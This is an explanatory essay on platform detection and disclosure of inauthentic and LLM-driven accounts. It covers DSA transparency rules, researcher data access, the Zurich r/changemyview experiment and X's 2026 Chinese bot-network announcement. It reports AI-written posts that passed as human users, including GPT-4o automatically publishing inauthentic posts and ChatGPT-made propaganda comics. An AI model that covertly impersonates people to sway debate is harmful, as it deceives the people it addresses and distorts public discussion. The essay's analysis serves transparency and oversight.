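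For the NATO centre's report, researchers built a workflow in which GPT-4o wrote posts and software published them on every platform in the test, with no person involved after the initial setup. The removal rates in the table cover the sellers' accounts, not the ones that published these posts.

The report also includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake profiles, which found that newer inauthentic accounts spend less time boosting one another and more time commenting under posts by journalists and influencers, often with AI-written text. In discussions of Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic. That figure depends on the company's own software, whose errors outsiders can't check, and covers only one heated subject. It also doesn't show how many of the profiles the platforms later removed.

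The closest thing to a removal rate for LLM-driven accounts comes from the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, because the researchers handed over a list of their accounts. Reddit had caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%). With so few accounts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 76%, even for operators who worked in exactly the same way. Most operators would work differently, since few would spend months arguing in one forum whose moderators are alert to bad faith.

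## How much platforms should reveal

The Zurich researchers handed over a complete list of their accounts, but platforms rarely release complete lists of the accounts they remove. Whether they should depends partly on who gets the information. A platform can give reasons to the user it acted against, show notices to other users, share data with researchers, or publish details of its detection methods.

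### Reasons for the affected user

Suspended users can't answer an accusation that the platform hasn't explained. Users whom X suspended in March 2026 for "indiscriminate following" had this problem. An explanation may also help people learn a rule that they broke by accident.

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from automated moderation tools worked about as well as those from human moderators, so a platform could provide them cheaply.

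Moderators chose which removals to explain, so they may have favoured users who were likely to improve anyway. The study is also weak evidence about bots, because an operator who learns to hide better will have fewer posts removed too, and a disposable account has no later posts to count. Many of the explanations covered a forum's norms, which someone deceiving the forum on purpose could learn from its rules. The study therefore supports explaining removals to genuine users, including those a platform has wrongly flagged.

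The main objection to giving reasons for enforcement is that they also help operators. An operator whose account is suspended already knows the platform has found it, so the reason adds only a clue about how. Disclosing a shadowban reveals much more, because the restriction works best when the operator doesn't notice it.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to provide a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, stops payments, or suspends an account. The platform must provide the statement no later than the day the restriction begins. It must give the facts it relied on, say whether it used automated means, identify the law or rule behind the decision, and explain how to challenge it. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article.

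However, the duty applies only if the platform knows the user's contact details, and it does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, links this exception to manipulation through bots and fake accounts. A platform therefore does not have to explain itself to somebody whose 1,000 fake accounts advertise a cryptocurrency scam. But the exception does not cover an operator in Vienna who posts covertly for a political party, because the content isn't commercial. Legislators may have wanted to stop platforms from calling political speech spam and silencing it without explanation.

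The exception also relies on a judgement that may be wrong. Suppose a spam filter suspends a trader in Lyon for posting many similar lists of concert merchandise. The lists aren't deceptive, so the law entitles the trader to reasons. But the platform believes they are spam, so it will probably send none, and the trader won't know what to dispute.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that this was about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested. These figures cover every kind of moderation, and people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so 30% is not the error rate for all decisions or for bot suspensions.

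Suspended users have a harder time appealing outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under the Act, though their decisions don't bind the platforms. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre complains that platforms often fail to send it the disputed content, and in those cases it decides for the user by default. It also urges platforms to make sure EU users can challenge account suspensions.

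### Notices to other users

People who have argued with an inauthentic account, or changed their minds because of it, have an interest in knowing it was fake. The moderators of r/changemyview told their whole forum about the Zurich accounts, so anyone who had awarded one a delta could reconsider. An ordinary suspension notice looks the same whether the account was fake or belonged to a real person who made threats, so it doesn't give readers that chance.

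A public notice that an account was fake could do serious harm if it was wrong. In the earlier example, where 2% of accounts were bots and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of people, about a third of the flagged accounts were genuine. Public notices would tell those people's friends and customers that they were fake. X later restored 99% of the accounts that its faulty filter caught in March, so nearly all notices on those accounts would have been false. A platform could avoid much of this harm by posting a notice only after an appeal had failed or the time to appeal had passed.

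The DSA does not generally require platforms to tell people that an account they talked to was fake, although an online marketplace must try to inform buyers when it learns that a product it helped sell them was illegal. The Act does forbid misleading signals of authenticity. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anybody could buy a blue checkmark that suggested X had verified the account. About €45 million of the fine was for the checkmark, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026).

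### Details of detection methods

Research on strategic classification gives the clearest reason for keeping detection methods secret. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) models a game in which one player publishes a rule for sorting people and the others spend money or effort changing their features to get a better result. In the simplest case, a person changes if passing the test is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes.

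In November 2026, a Reddit account registered in 2022 cost 46.2 cents more than a new one. Suppose Reddit announced that only accounts from 2022 or earlier could post links. An operator who expected links to earn an extra 20 cents per account would not buy the older accounts, while one who expected an extra dollar would. Publishing a rule therefore does little damage when the feature it checks is expensive to fake. But if Reddit announced that a blank biography counted against an account, operators would fill in the biographies and the signal would soon be useless.

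A platform can allow for such changes by setting a stricter threshold, but genuine newcomers then have to meet it too.

Secrecy can also cause errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies the same game when people have to guess the rule. The designer expects them to respond to the real rule, but they respond to their guesses, so the designer may misclassify more of them. The paper calls the additional error the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions under which publishing the rule is better for the designer.

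These models don't describe bots very well, because an operator with many cheap accounts can experiment. Losing a few accounts at 1.3 cents each may be enough to discover a simple posting limit. The spammer whom Nikita Bier described changed methods 40 times in six months, apparently in response to X's blocks and not to anything X had published. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes Chinese operators who had also studied Facebook closely. They uploaded a work report to ChatGPT that discussed Facebook's groups, advertising tools, recommendations and reporting system. These cases show that operators want to know how platforms work, but not how much more they would learn from official disclosure.

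Some detection methods can still work after platforms publish them. Facebook's engineers published the formula behind PreAttacK, which scores new accounts by their friend requests. An operator who knows the formula still can't see which users receive most of their requests from fake accounts. A platform could also publish its error rates for different groups without revealing any detection signals. That would expose problems such as the one Antonakaki and Ioannidis found on Telegram, where a detector wrongly flagged 27% of Iran-aligned channels but no Israeli ones.

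According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to explain their algorithms to regulators. A regulator can then examine a detection system without making it public.

### The EU's public database

The DSA also requires platforms to send statements of reasons to a public database "without undue delay" and in a form that allows outside scrutiny. Recital 66 of the official text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), calls for real-time updates where possible. In the 180 days to early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, or about 21 million a day. Platforms made 43% of the decisions entirely by automated means. The most common ground was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", a category that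 could cover many kinds of violation.

Researchers can learn little about fake accounts from these entries. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million entries that eight large social platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. The entries contain only metadata, so nobody can match one to a particular post or user. Earlier studies had also found that the database lacks a clear format for some decisions, including actions against accounts.

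Platforms submit some entries late. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay after a decision was 30.9 days. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat had practically none. Many of the fake accounts that platforms remove may never appear in the database, because the exception for commercial spam means platforms don't have to send spammers a statement and so have none to submit.

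### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to data from very large platforms. Eligible researchers can get data that is already public, such as posts and follower counts. "Vetted" researchers can request internal data, which might include sign-in records or enforcement outcomes. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks to the EU or what platforms do about them, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides whether they qualify. Platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken their security.

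The system for requesting platforms' internal data opened on 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied that day for TikTok data and was rejected on 19 February 2026. Regulators found that the team had failed five of seven requirements, including proof of its independence from commercial interests and its ability to keep data secure. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the rejection.

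By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for platform data and none had received any, a European Commission official told Brandstätter (2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The official said the process was improving. The Commission had met platforms the day before to help launch the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

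Peers reports that Reddit became a very large platform under the Act only in August 2026. The additional duties begin four months after designation, so researchers should be able to request Reddit's internal data from about the end of the year. To identify the accounts in a future experiment like Zurich's, researchers would still need the experimenters' own list, but Reddit's records could show when Reddit detected each account and why.

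Researchers' access to public data has caused the most open conflict. About €40 million of X's €120 million fine concerned obstacles to researchers, including terms that forbade them to collect public posts automatically. X has challenged the fine in court, arguing in part that the Commission's conditions for seeing documents made it hard to prepare a defence (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026, *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*). The United States has announced that it will join X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

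In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan in which X will screen researchers' applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape it. X has six months, until January 2027, to make these changes (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). An outside auditor must then check them. The board of national regulators had judged the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider.

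Even if X complies fully, researchers may not see what suspended accounts posted, because those posts are no longer public.

### Takedown archives and threat reports

For several years Twitter filled that gap voluntarily, often releasing a covert network's posts to researchers or the public after removing its accounts. The research on coordination described earlier depended heavily on these releases. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes how outsiders used them. Her former employer, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024.

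The last major example came on 26 October 2022, when Twitter gave a group of researchers posts from six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. It linked three to China and three to Iran. The networks published 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. Without the posts, outsiders would have known only that supporters of foreign governments had run six networks during an election.

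Elon Musk bought Twitter the next day. DiResta writes that cooperation between platforms and researchers became politically toxic within months, as Republicans in Congress and others called it censorship. X largely stopped sharing information about influence networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory later closed. DiResta is hardly neutral about this, since she helped run the work that critics attacked, but the figures for the six networks show why the archives were useful.

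OpenAI launched ChatGPT five weeks after Twitter's October 2022 data release. Unless X has shared data since then without announcing it, researchers have no Twitter archive of networks that used ChatGPT. Studies that test detectors on the old archives mostly test them on human writing and simpler automation.

Company threat reports have lasted longer than archives, and Meta and OpenAI both published them in 2026. A threat report describes a network's aims and methods, usually with a few screenshots, but the company chooses the cases and the evidence. Archives let other people ask their own questions, such as how many tweets got no likes. Companies that signed the EU's disinformation code also publish regular reports on their policies and enforcement. The first since the code gained formal status under the DSA appeared in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation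 signatories publish first 2026 reports*.

### X's announcement of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said 200 of them could distort a "legitimate debate" over AI and energy in the United States. These 200 claimed that data centres raised household electricity bills and strained the grid, and some posted cartoons of data centre owners getting rich at the public's expense. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* noted that X published several examples but no list of accounts. TechRadar pointed out that X also gave no details of the operators, their ties to China or the size of their audience.

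The examples let outsiders learn more. At least two of the images had appeared in OpenAI's June report, according to TechSpot's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*. They came from a campaign OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", whose operators it thought probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The operators had asked ChatGPT for comics about rising prices in a power grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power companies bid to guarantee future supply. The accounts then posted the comics beside links to genuine news stories.

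Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who found the 2024 network of reply accounts, noticed the hashtag "capacityauction" in X's screenshots. He searched for it in a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts, all from January, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and each had posted only two or three times before X suspended it.

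| Question | X's announcement | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| How many accounts were there? | About 200,000, of which 200 posted about data centres | Linvill identified at least 59 of the 200 |
| Who ran them? | "Suspected Chinese" operators | Probably a private company working for provincial governments, according to OpenAI |
| When did they post? | Not stated | The 90 posts Linvill found dated from January |
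| How many people responded? | Not stated | Nobody, for the 59 accounts; OpenAI found no meaningful spread |
| What did the other 199,800 accounts do? | Not stated | Unknown |
| How did X find and link the accounts? | Not stated | Unknown |

Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts". That is probably close to the truth, although people can see a post without responding to it, and his search could find only accounts that had used the hashtag. He did not account for the other 141 or so. OpenAI's finding that the campaign had little effect is more credible because it goes against the company's interest in public support for data centres.

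The missing details mattered because the announcement came during a heated political argument. Axios reported it in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), a headline that suggested a much larger effect than anyone had found. DiResta complained that politicians were talking as if the 200 accounts were 200,000 and had manufactured the opposition. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of respondents opposed new data centres near them, up 12 points from February and March. The posts that Linvill found came before the February and March survey, so they are a poor explanation for the rise.

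The 200 accounts may also have been a minor part of something larger. Graphika separately linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese operation, and found that they had posted about AI and data centres (Radio Big Boy, 2026). On 30 January, Bier had said that the Chinese government was flooding X's search results with pornography from a pool of 5 to 10 million older accounts (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). X's 200,000 accounts would be 2% to 4% of that pool, but X did not say whether they belonged to it.

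In August 2019, during the Hong Kong protests, Twitter announced a Chinese network of almost the same size, with 936 accounts at the centre and a spam network of about 200,000 around them. Unlike X in 2026, Twitter released the central accounts' posts, so researchers could examine the most important part of the network.

### Options between secrecy and full disclosure

X could have revealed much more in August without describing its detection system. Several intermediate options would each have answered different questions.

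| Option | What it would have added in August | What operators would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release of accounts and posts | What all 200 accounts posted, and when | Little about their own accounts | May include people wrongly removed |
| Aggregate figures | Total views and the time before suspension | Almost nothing | Outsiders can't check them |
| Vetted access | A check on the evidence linking the accounts to China | Little, if researchers keep it confidential | Slow |
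| Independent audit | An estimate of how many of the 200,000 were genuine | Little, if the signals stay private | Depends on the auditor's judgement |
| Notice naming the rule broken | Nothing for the public | A small clue | May be too vague for an appeal |

Delayed release would have suited this case best. The accounts that Linvill found had posted two or three times when X suspended them, probably in January, so X had seven months to investigate any links before it announced anything. An operator who loses 200 accounts already knows which ones they were, but other operators might study a published list for shared features, which is a reason to remove technical data such as network addresses. In its public archives, Twitter replaced the names of smaller accounts with codes, which gave some protection to people it had removed by mistake.

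Aggregate figures are the easiest for a platform to release, and they could show how many people the accounts reached, which is what most people wanted to know. If X had reported that the 200 accounts received, say, 5,000 views in total, few politicians could have blamed them for national opposition. Figures for how long fake accounts stay up, how many people see them and how many X later restores would also be far more useful than another count of removed accounts. Outsiders would have to trust X's numbers, though, unless it also released the posts.

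Vetted researchers could examine evidence that a public archive should leave out, such as shared devices or sign-in locations. At the current pace, they would be checking an announcement many months after public debate about it had ended. This kind of access is better suited to less urgent questions, such as whether a detector makes more mistakes about second-language writers.

A notice that names only the rule, such as "platform manipulation" or "indiscriminate following", protects detection methods but can leave a genuine user with nothing to answer. The platform could also describe conduct the user already knows about, for example "you sent 400 similar replies in one day". Someone running inauthentic accounts would learn roughly what attracted attention, but a genuine merchandise trader could explain the replies. This would also better fit Article 17, which requires the facts behind a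 decision as well as the rule.

Moore argues for regular audits by an independent body, since platforms' own estimates of fake accounts are inconsistent and outsiders can't assess them. The DSA requires independent audits of very large platforms, but Moore notes that it does not require those platforms to count their fake accounts. Counts of ordinary users also need checking. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even if 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists are added to the residents, YouTube's figure is 65% higher than the total. Google attributed this to the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although the figures were for signed-in users.

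A large enough sample is easy to obtain. Musk claimed in 2022, while he was trying to abandon his purchase of Twitter, that the company had estimated its share of fake accounts from only 100 profiles. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen accounts are fake, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If 500 of 10,000 are fake, the plausible range is 4.6% to 5.4%.

Judging each account correctly is harder. Suppose auditors miss 30% of fake accounts and wrongly label 1% of genuine ones as fake. They would report that 1.7% of accounts were fake on a platform where the true share was 1%, and 7.9% where it was 10%. An auditor who could see sign-in records would make fewer mistakes than one who could see only public profiles, and could check for remaining errors by asking a sample of flagged users to prove they were genuine.
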